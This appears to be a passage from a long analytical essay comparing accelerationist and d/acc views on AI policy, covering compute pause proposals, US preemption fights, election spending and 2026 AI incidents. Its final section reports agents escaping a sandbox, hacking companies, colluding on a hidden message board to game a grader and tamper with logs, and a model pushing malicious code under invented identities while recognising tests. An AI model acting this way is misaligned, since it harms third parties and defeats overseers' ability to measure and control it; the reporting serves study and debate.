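He admits that liability and the pause are "only temporary stopgaps." He writes that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. Better methods would also weaken a pause while it lasted. If researchers learned each year to get the same results with a third of the computing power, they would need only a ninth of it after two years, which would nearly cancel a 90 percent reduction. A 99 percent reduction would remain much more effective.

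Accelerationists have strong arguments against a global switch, starting with the danger of misuse. a16z objected to SB 1047's much smaller shutdown rule, arguing that criminals could exploit a "kill switch" as easily as regulators could. Buterin's version would be a far more tempting target, because it requires signatures from three bodies, and anyone who hacked or blackmailed one of them could halt AI worldwide. If each body had an independent 2 percent chance per year of wrongly failing to sign, the chance of a mistaken pause would be about 6 percent a year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce it to about 0.1 percent, but a body that saw a real danger could then not halt AI without persuading another.

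Buterin's design limits how a dictator could use the switch. The three bodies could stop everyone's AI, including their own governments', but they could not direct it or keep it for themselves. They could still threaten a shutdown to demand money or political concessions.

Enforcement would be difficult too. During a pause, a country with secret hardware that ignored the signatures could increase its computing power relative to everyone else by a factor of 10 or 100. Buterin himself argues that general attempts to slow technology are unstable because whoever cheats the most gets ahead. He proposes random inspections, and it helps that the most advanced chip factories are few, enormous and hard to hide. But by the time he wrote, companies had already installed millions of AI chips without the lock.

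A pause would also delay AI's benefits. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, two years without it would mean about 12 million more deaths. Hospitals that relied on AI in data centers would lose it too, because the all-or-nothing design allows no exceptions. This is a good reason to use the switch only in a real emergency, but a weaker reason not to build one, since the world would lose few of AI's benefits as long as the required signatures were issued.

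No government had adopted the weekly signature system by December 2026.

### Buterin against "e/acc, but decentralized"

People who fear a global switch might prefer to give everyone powerful AI and let nobody control it. Buterin calls this being "an e/acc, but decentralized". He notes that some supporters of this approach call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

He objects that spreading AI widely leaves everyone exposed if attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a million people have an AI that can help them make a deadly virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of making one. The chance of at least one attack is then about 63 percent a year. After a few attacks, frightened people might hand power to a protector who never gives it up, so decentralization could lead to the dictatorship its supporters want to avoid.

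Like polytheistic AI, it also doesn't prevent humans as a whole from losing power to AIs.

Supporters of decentralized AI can reply that the same technology would help millions of people develop treatments and detect attacks. a16z adds that governments and the public can examine open models more easily than closed ones. These are real advantages, but they don't guarantee that defenders will keep up with attackers. Midha seems to recognize this, because he called for more investment in defensive AI. But he wanted that investment to equip defense departments and law enforcement, whereas Buterin wants people to depend less on such protectors.

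### What accelerationists won in Washington

Accelerationists gained influence when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Andreessen had supported his campaign, and Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became a senior White House adviser on AI. In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made accelerating innovation the first of its three pillars, starting with removing "red tape and onerous regulation". It also encouraged companies to release open-weight models such as Llama 3. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) reports that the plan called for a "try-first" culture in which businesses adopt AI sooner.

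Parts of the plan also fit d/acc. It called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, stronger cybersecurity for infrastructure, and research into how AI models work internally.

The accelerationists' larger goal was to override state AI laws. The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on such laws into that summer's budget bill. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes a version that would have tied states' broadband money to obeying the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Trump signed the bill without it on July 4, as PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* notes.

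The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers these efforts up to late November 2026, and the table shows where the main measures stood by then.

| Measure | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Speeds up AI and steers federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" rules | White House policy, not a statute |
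| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Sets up a team to sue states over AI laws and withholds some broadband money | No court ruling yet on its case against state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendations only |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Argues that federal law already overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
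| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Would limit new state rules for AI developers | A bill in Congress |

State laws such as SB 53 therefore remained in place, but federal pressure may have influenced states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because the state had already postponed the law in 2025.

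The best argument for a national rule is that a small company can't afford to follow 50 different ones. The argument is weaker for laws like SB 53, whose main duties fall on the largest developers. A single rule also conflicts with e/acc's case for variety, because a ban on state AI laws would end most experiments with different rules.

### Andreessen's firm and the 2026 elections

a16z also spent heavily on elections. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that August on Leading the Future, a new group with $100 million from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers. It was a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. A rival network, Public First, supported safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

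The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that $21.3 million of this went to a single race for Congress in New York. Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety bill, lost that race in June. He said the spending had helped draw attention to AI.

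Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by October 26 with $34 million still in cash. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost anyway, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

White (2026) counted cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, spending $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White adds that they won every race in which their candidates were already safe. Because the totals include cryptocurrency money, they don't show how voters felt about AI regulation in particular.

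The elections gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027, which could decide the future of the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early draft from the pair, which a safety group criticized for doing too little about advanced AI. The later bill would stop states from adding new requirements for developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents.

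On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum. If Congress required companies to report an incident within 72 hours, for instance, California could still require a report within 24. Accelerationists had begun 2025 hoping to block state AI laws for ten years, but Trahan's proposal would let states keep any law that protected people more than the federal one.

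## March 2026: what the two founders agree on and where they still differ

On 25 March 2026, Verdon and Buterin debated on the a16z crypto show. They spent more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization before reaching what the show lists as "the core disagreement". They then spent about 18 minutes on open hardware and about 18 on autonomous AI agents, but only eight on whether anyone should slow AI down.

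The setting slightly favored Verdon. Andreessen's firm, a16z, produces the podcast, and Eddy Lazzarin, one of the hosts, also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". On April 9 the firm released the debate again on its main podcast as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The new title suits the dispute, because both men worry a great deal about who will hold power.

### Two remedies for concentrated power

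Buterin named two main risks in the debate, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. The first is proliferation, in which a very powerful technology reaches the wrong hands. The second is permanent dictatorship, in which AI could help a government crush dissent before it forms. He had warned about this second risk in 2023, and said in the debate that it keeps him awake at night.

Verdon shares the fear of concentrated power but proposes a different remedy. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, he believes broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. He also thinks people who slow down to build safeguards may let less scrupulous rivals pull ahead.

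Street protests show how the remedies differ. Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025) reports that Buterin said at a d/acc event in Berkeley in 2025 that facial recognition had made protesting much riskier in authoritarian countries. If every technology improves at the same rate, protesters' phones and police cameras both get better, but the protesters might still lose because the police also have the databases and the power to arrest people.

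Buterin would put more effort into tools that mainly help the people being watched. One is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. In *My techno-optimism*, he describes using one to prove that you are a citizen without revealing which citizen you are. Protesters could use such proofs to hold an honest online vote that the police couldn't trace.

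Verdon's remedy has worked fairly well among AI companies so far. DeepSeek, for example, quickly caught up with OpenAI. But a government doesn't compete with its citizens for customers, so there is less reason to expect competition to weaken its hold on them. The history of the internet is also mixed. It gave millions of people a way to publish, but a handful of platforms then came to control much of what people see.

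Defense doesn't automatically spread power. Buterin writes in his 2025 sequel, *d/acc*, that he wants the kind of defense found in Switzerland or Zomia, not the lords and castles of the Middle Ages. A castle protected its lord, who could then do as he liked with the villagers outside. Buterin's approach therefore works only if ordinary people can afford the defenses and run them without permission from those in power.

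Buterin also wants the capability to pause compute in case AI needs to be slowed down. Verdon would probably see that as another concentration of power. One chapter of *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, his interview with the physicist Steve Hsu later in 2026, was titled "Doomers Power Centralization".

### Open hardware and local AI

Local AI runs on a person's own computer instead of in a company's data center. Open hardware is equipment whose design anyone can inspect. Together they could give people an AI that no company can spy on or switch off, which would suit both men.

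Verdon also has a commercial interest in the subject. His company, Extropic, designs chips that use the random behavior of electronic components to run generative AI. In 2025 its researchers calculated that such a chip could match a graphics processor on a simple image task with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. If savings close to that carried over to large language models, many more people could run a powerful model at home.

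But cheaper computing wouldn't necessarily make people more equal. Suppose a household spends $1,000 on AI hardware and a company spends $10 billion, and a new chip does 100 times as much work per dollar. Both get 100 times as much computing, but the company still has ten million times as much as the household. The household gains privacy and independence, which are worth having, but it is no better able to compete with the company.

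*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* raises a related objection to Buterin, that blockchains and voting schemes don't change who makes and owns AI hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training leading models, TSMC manufactures them, and a few cloud companies own the largest clusters. The objection applies to Verdon too, since faster progress with the same few suppliers would make those suppliers richer.

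Buterin's support for open hardware also has to fit with his proposal for a global pause, which depends on a lock that owners of industrial AI chips couldn't remove. People could still inspect the design, which would help them trust that the lock did nothing else. But they couldn't be free to change it, and that freedom is the main attraction of open hardware for many of its supporters.

### A delay of four years, or of 400

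Buterin said in the debate that he doesn't oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He thinks the world would be safer if AGI took eight years to arrive instead of four. According to Coinlive, he considers a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable.

These figures are consistent with his estimate of the risk, which was 8 to 10 percent in 2023 and 2024. Suppose again that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the 60 million deaths each year. Counting only people now alive, a four-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by

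4 × 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.3 percentage points

or about one thirtieth of the risk as Buterin sees it. Over 400 years, the same assumption gives 2.4 billion deaths, equal to 29 percent of the present population. That is about three times the entire risk, so even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would cost too much. The longer calculation is crude, because most of the people who would die haven't been born yet, and Buterin didn't present his view this way. But it shows how someone can take extinction seriously and still reject a very long delay.

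His answer also separates him from some of the people e/acc supporters call decels. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* would accept a delay of millions of years for a small cut in existential risk, so by its standard 400 years is negligible. Buterin, like Verdon, cares much more about people who need the technology soon.

Buterin was less sure that anyone can choose the eight-year path. This partly concedes the point to Verdon, who doubts that anyone can steer a society from the top. Buterin had already written in *My techno-optimism* that somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics processors. But a four-year delay is much easier to achieve than a permanent ban, because it means restraining a few companies with enormous data centers for a limited time, before cheaper chips let many others do the same work.

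Buterin also complained in the debate about "extremely imbalanced acceleration", saying that some people in American cities create advanced technology while others nearby are homeless. He argued that more computing power can't speed up the kind of progress that involves people and respects their individual circumstances.

This is a fair reminder that getting AI sooner doesn't guarantee that people will share in its benefits. But homelessness is an awkward example for him. Many economists blame the shortage of homes in rich American cities partly on rules that stop people from building them, so an accelerationist could use the example to argue for faster building.

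### Autonomous agents and blockchains

Shaw Walters, who joined the debate, founded a company that makes software for building AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. Verdon has long expected fully non-biological AIs to live alongside humans, while Buterin prefers tools that keep people involved. Two months after the debate, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), Buterin discussed the danger of relying too much on automated systems and promoted "sanctuary technology", which gives people safety and helps them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

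The four men then discussed whether cryptocurrency could serve as a "trust layer" between humans and AI. Suppose you hire an AI agent to translate a book for $500. The agent has no passport and can't open a bank account, but it can hold the secret key to an account on a blockchain. You could put the $500 into a program on the blockchain that pays the agent when the translation arrives, so neither of you would have to trust the other with the money.

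This works well when a computer can check the condition, such as whether a file arrived by Friday, but much less well when the condition is whether the translation is good. It also creates a safety problem, because no bank can freeze the agent's money if the agent starts doing harm. Buterin values cryptocurrency partly because it protects people from institutions that might cut them off, and it would protect a dangerous agent in the same way.

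Some people also hope to govern AI through votes on a blockchain. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* points out that such votes can take weeks, while AI changes quickly, and that voting power is usually proportional to the number of tokens a voter owns. An AI company could therefore buy a large share of the votes meant to restrain it.

Buterin has seen this problem in Ethereum, whose supporters once used a tool called Carbonvote to measure opinion on contentious decisions. Carbonvote counted people's holdings of the currency, so a few wealthy owners dominated the result. He suggests combining several signs of membership, such as attendance at events and past contributions. This would make votes harder to buy but would not speed up voting.

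### What the two sides agree on

Buterin and the accelerationists agree about the harm of delay more than their labels suggest. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls the benefits of technology "really friggin massive" and warns that arguments against growth have often led to harm. He says the 1970s theory that growth would soon exhaust the Earth's resources helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India. Verdon also argues for growth, saying that delay would deprive future people of enormous benefits.

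One of Buterin's main reasons for sympathizing with e/acc is that he thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too cautious about approving medicines. In his view, medical ethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle out of the same concern for people who die waiting.

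Buterin cites malaria vaccines as an example of harmful delay. European regulators gave the first one a favorable review in 2015, but the World Health Organization didn't recommend it for wide use until 2021, after trial programs in three African countries. In those years, malaria was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. The programs answered real questions about side effects, but children elsewhere had to wait for the vaccine.

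Buterin can consistently want faster approval for medicines and slower development of the most powerful AI, because the risks differ. Doctors can give a new vaccine to a few thousand volunteers and stop if something goes wrong. A superintelligent AI that escaped human control would put everyone at risk at once, including people who never agreed to take part.

Both sides also favor open source. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that governments should let open-source AI spread freely and compete with large companies. Verdon sees open source as protection against control by a few. But in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin asked whether the public might prefer to ban research into extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and require developers to publish the models they can still build. Andreessen instead wants developers to be free to publish any model. Both policies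 carry risk because attackers can use published models too.

Both founders also hope humans will augment themselves. Verdon expects people to enhance themselves with AI, and Buterin would go as far as uploading minds to computers, so neither insists that intelligence stay in a biological body. But Buterin wants humans to merge with AI so that they stay in charge, and he would lose one of his main hopes for a good future if brain implants turned out to be useless. Verdon could be disappointed by that and still welcome a civilization run by conscious machines.

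Andreessen's June 2023 essay also recommends several of the defenses that Buterin proposed five months later. Andreessen wanted governments and companies to use AI to defend against hackers and biological attacks. He suggested that people fight deepfakes by using cryptographic signatures to verify themselves and their videos.

Andreessen, however, had only human attackers in mind. Speaking to James Ellis for *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), he still argued that AI is best understood as code. He wants defenses built while everything else moves as fast as possible. Buterin wants defense to come before speed when they conflict, and he wants defenses that work against AI systems as well as people.

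### Whether d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc

D/acc keeps some of the premises that define e/acc and drops others. It doesn't fit Buterin's 2023 description of it as a subspecies of e/acc, because a subspecies would keep all of those premises and add to them.

| E/acc premise | What d/acc does with it |
|---|---|
| Technology brings huge benefits, and delay is costly | Keeps it |
| Civilization should expand to other planets and the stars | Keeps it |
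| Central authorities know too little and may abuse their power | Keeps most of it, but accepts some government intervention |
| Free competition will find the best uses of technology | Drops it |
| Speeding up all technology is better than choosing a direction | Drops it |
| People should help along a physical tendency toward growth | Doesn't use it |
| Intelligence need not stay human | Changes it: minds may leave the body, but humans should keep control |

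Buterin describes e/acc as appreciating the benefits of progress and wanting to bring them sooner. By that definition, he is right that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc. But Verdon and Bayeslord also wrote in their 2022 notes that progress needs no steering, which Buterin denies. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* likewise thinks the main disagreement is over whether markets align technology with human interests by themselves. If that belief defines e/acc, d/acc is a separate but closely related position with a different view of markets.

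Buterin seems to have been mostly trying to win people over, since the remark comes from a list in which he explains d/acc to eight groups. He also calls it a subspecies of techno-libertarianism and of solarpunk, a movement that imagines a green and cooperative future. Right after the line for e/acc, he tells effective altruists that d/acc rebrands their own idea of differential technology development. Many e/acc supporters would dislike sharing a label with effective altruists. The descriptions can all be partly true, because d/acc borrows from each group.

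Verdon's position is also more moderate in conversation than in his slogans. In his 2024 debate with Leahy, he eventually agreed that banning some technologies might be right, according to a listener's notes in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. The listener leaned toward e/acc in practice and was annoyed at how long the answer took. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, nicknamed the more reasonable Verdon "Actually Based Beff Jezos". Buterin's claim fits this version of e/acc much better. If both men accept that some technologies might deserve a ban, they can argue about which ones and who should decide.

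### What the delay-or-monopoly polls can show

Buterin's polls from November 2023 are relevant to the question of who should decide. He asked people to suppose that a technology was too dangerous for everyone to use freely, and to choose between a monopoly on it and a ten-year delay. He ran the poll on three platforms for each of three possible monopolists. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

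Buterin concluded that plans to license a few AI developers are unpopular because people don't want anyone to monopolize something so powerful. He thought an outright ban on the most advanced research might therefore be more popular than licensing, even though a ban is stricter.

Delay won all nine polls, but the polls weren't independent. The same people could vote in several of them, and someone who distrusts a corporate monopoly may well distrust a government monopoly for similar reasons. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the 1-in-512 odds of winning nine separate coin tosses would suggest.

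The 
respondents had also chosen to take part, and having more of them wouldn't have solved that problem. In 1936 the Literary Digest, an American magazine, collected more than two million replies to a poll on the presidential election and predicted that Alf Landon would win easily. Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had drawn many of its names from lists of telephone and car owners, who were richer than most voters, and Roosevelt's opponents were more likely to reply.

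Buterin's followers aren't a random sample of any larger group, so the usual margin of error, about 9 points for a 67 percent result in a random sample of 100 people, means little for his polls. Many of his followers probably like Ethereum because they distrust central authority, which would make them unusually hostile to a monopoly.

The results are still evidence about the views of people who like technology. Most of Buterin's followers preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, although one might expect them to be more impatient for AI than the general public. This should surprise an accelerationist who assumes that everyone in technology circles would reject any delay.

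But the polls can't show that these people prefer delay to the future Verdon wants. Buterin's question excluded free access, so nobody could vote for many competing AIs. A better poll would add that option and use a random sample of the public. It could also include a question about a four-year delay, the length Buterin defended in 2026.

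## July to December 2026: how AI incidents and cyberattacks bear on the dispute

Until the summer of 2026, accelerationists and their critics argued about AI mostly from theory, history and staged tests. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without being asked to. By September the heads of the largest AI laboratories wanted a slower pace, and in November a British security agency warned of a marked rise in attacks by people using AI.

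### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

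OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at the company for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's repost of their report (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings for July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents were working in separate environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board, where METR counted more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

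People disagreed at first about why the agents broke in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that they did it to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Nobody had given them that goal, but it was useful for getting a high score, which is the pattern the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

This counts heavily against Andreessen's 2023 claim that an AI can no more have goals than a toaster can. A faulty toaster doesn't set up a message board with 700 others and spend days trying to fool a grader, as OpenAI's agents did. Someone defending Andreessen could correctly reply that people supplied the original goal, a high score, and that the agents only chose bad means. But OpenAI ran the test to measure its agents' abilities, and the agents worked to defeat the measurement. Owners who control a tool's purpose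 but not its methods have much less control than Andreessen assumed.

The break-in was far from an AI takeover. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about more capable agents with the same faults. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of them might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July attack is evidence that agents have these faults, but not for the rest of his forecast.

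About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined in the investigation were fake, so any account of the agents' motives relies on an unreliable record. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* criticized OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash.

The attack also bears on polytheistic AI, the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Hundreds of agents helped each other instead. One agent worked out that another had uploaded files, called this malicious and took no part. But all the agents belonged to one company and had similar tasks, so they had little reason to behave like rivals. Hugging Face's response is more encouraging for polytheistic AI. The company defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to a headline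 in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. One developer's AI therefore helped to resist another's, although this is little evidence of what would happen if the attacking AI were far stronger.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own tests had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agents had also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The institute had run a single hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible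 for 17 of the 19 such actions.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the testers deliberately gave seven models internet access and disabled the filters against cyber misuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sold its model in that form, so a customer shouldn't expect an AI to attack somebody in 10 out of 122 tasks.

The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), is more informative than the original incident because the researchers replayed the scenario with changes. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when they told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, which suggests that it had not attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. When they asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

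In the replays, Mythos 5 could often recognize the harm, but that did not stop the model. This makes it less convincing for accelerationists to answer Buterin's worry about AI goals by saying that today's models understand kindness very well.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, which may mean that Anthropic had fixed part of the problem. But their outputs also more often identified the situation as a test, so we can't determine from the replays whether these models attack less in general or only when they detect a test.

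There is a more innocent explanation for four other incidents, which Anthropic investigated itself. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe, so such behavior seems rare, at least in those transcripts. But if an agent did something like this once in a million tasks, and companies ran 10 million tasks a day, there would still be 10 incidents a day. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

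### AI-assisted attacks and the flaws in PHP

According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The warning has little to do with AI takeover, because people chose the targets, but it does bear on whether defense keeps up when everybody's tools improve.

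Repeated attempts can make a cyberattack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt on a hospital had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried 10 times would have about a 1 percent chance of getting in, and one who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance. But real attempts are rarely independent. If the hospital installs a missing patch, all 1,000 attempts to use that flaw will fail, which is why ordinary security practices such as patching still work so well.

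An accelerationist can fairly conclude that these attacks are a poor reason to hold AI back, because the existing defenses work. The agency's view supports Buterin's complaint about uninstalled air filters much more than the idea that the world mainly needs new defensive inventions. Speeding up all technology would not get a hospital to install its patches. The agency was describing one autumn's attacks, and its advice may not be enough against attackers with stronger models.

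Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, are evidence of what AI can do for defenders. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

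This episode supports accelerationists in one respect. The auditors used general-purpose models, which no government had asked anyone to develop for defense, so general progress in AI did improve security. But people had to decide to use those models to audit PHP, and to report the flaws instead of selling them. In the zero-day model of attack and defense, the auditors increased the number of flaws that defenders find first.

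Two flaws can't establish who is ahead overall, because nobody knows how many others attackers have found and kept to themselves.

A third finding should worry supporters of d/acc more. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which governments and companies intend to rely on for decades. The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Buterin counts cryptography among the technologies that most reliably favor defense. If AI can weaken it, people need to keep checking whether the technologies they classify as defensive still favor defense.

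### Open models on both sides of an attack

Buterin, Verdon and Andreessen all favor open source, so the attackers' use of cheap open models is a problem for both programs. A developer can cut off a criminal who uses its website, but it can't take back a model that the criminal has already downloaded.

Closing open models would not have stopped the attacks, because some attackers used resold access to closed ones. It might have made attacking more expensive, but it might also have hurt defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models against agents from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

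Companies disagreed about open-weight models over the summer. A public letter defended the models as part of the tradition of open-source software, but Anthropic did not sign it (Willison, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic warned in its own statement about the use of AI in cyberattacks and biological attacks, though Amodei added that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Andreessen's policy of free publication would not have kept these models from attackers, and neither would the ban Buterin raised in 2023, because it would cover only extremely advanced AI. The British warning covers only the attacks that open models make possible. A fair judgment of open models would have to compare those attacks with the ones they help to stop.

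### The calls for a slower pace

The AI labs had begun asking for regulation before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the Hugging Face attack can't be the only reason for what followed. By July 17, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but disagreed about the government's role.

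On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The employees were not yet asking for a slowdown, but wanted the tools in case one ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Buterin had given the same reason in January 2025 for building a compute pause capability, although the employees did not endorse his design.

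OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels." His argument that defenses should come before new capabilities is very close to the case for d/acc.

Amodei went further on September 12. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at a global agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that Jensen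 Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Buterin's proposed emergency pause would also last a year or two.

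Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead over China and its limits on chip exports. Buterin would rather restrict every country equally than help one of them win.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the general pace. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a laboratory finishes a model every 120 days and immediately uses it to develop the next, the wait would lengthen each cycle to 180 to 210 days, and the laboratory would complete about two models a year instead of three. The real effect would be smaller, because the laboratory could keep using the older model during the wait.

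The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans in intelligence. A year earlier, Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed stricter AI regulation.

Some accelerationist writers also saw a case for going slower. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) writes that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Rao accepts the accelerationists' goal and disputes only the quickest way to reach it.

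### Whether one company can slow down alone

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training without any law requiring it, which at first looks like evidence against Buterin's view that profit alone does not select safe technologies. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

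But the pauses lasted only weeks, and Amodei thinks a useful pause would last a year or two. OpenAI also had private reasons to stop, because agents that break out of a company's own systems threaten its business as well as the public. A company has much less private reason to give up a year's progress to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

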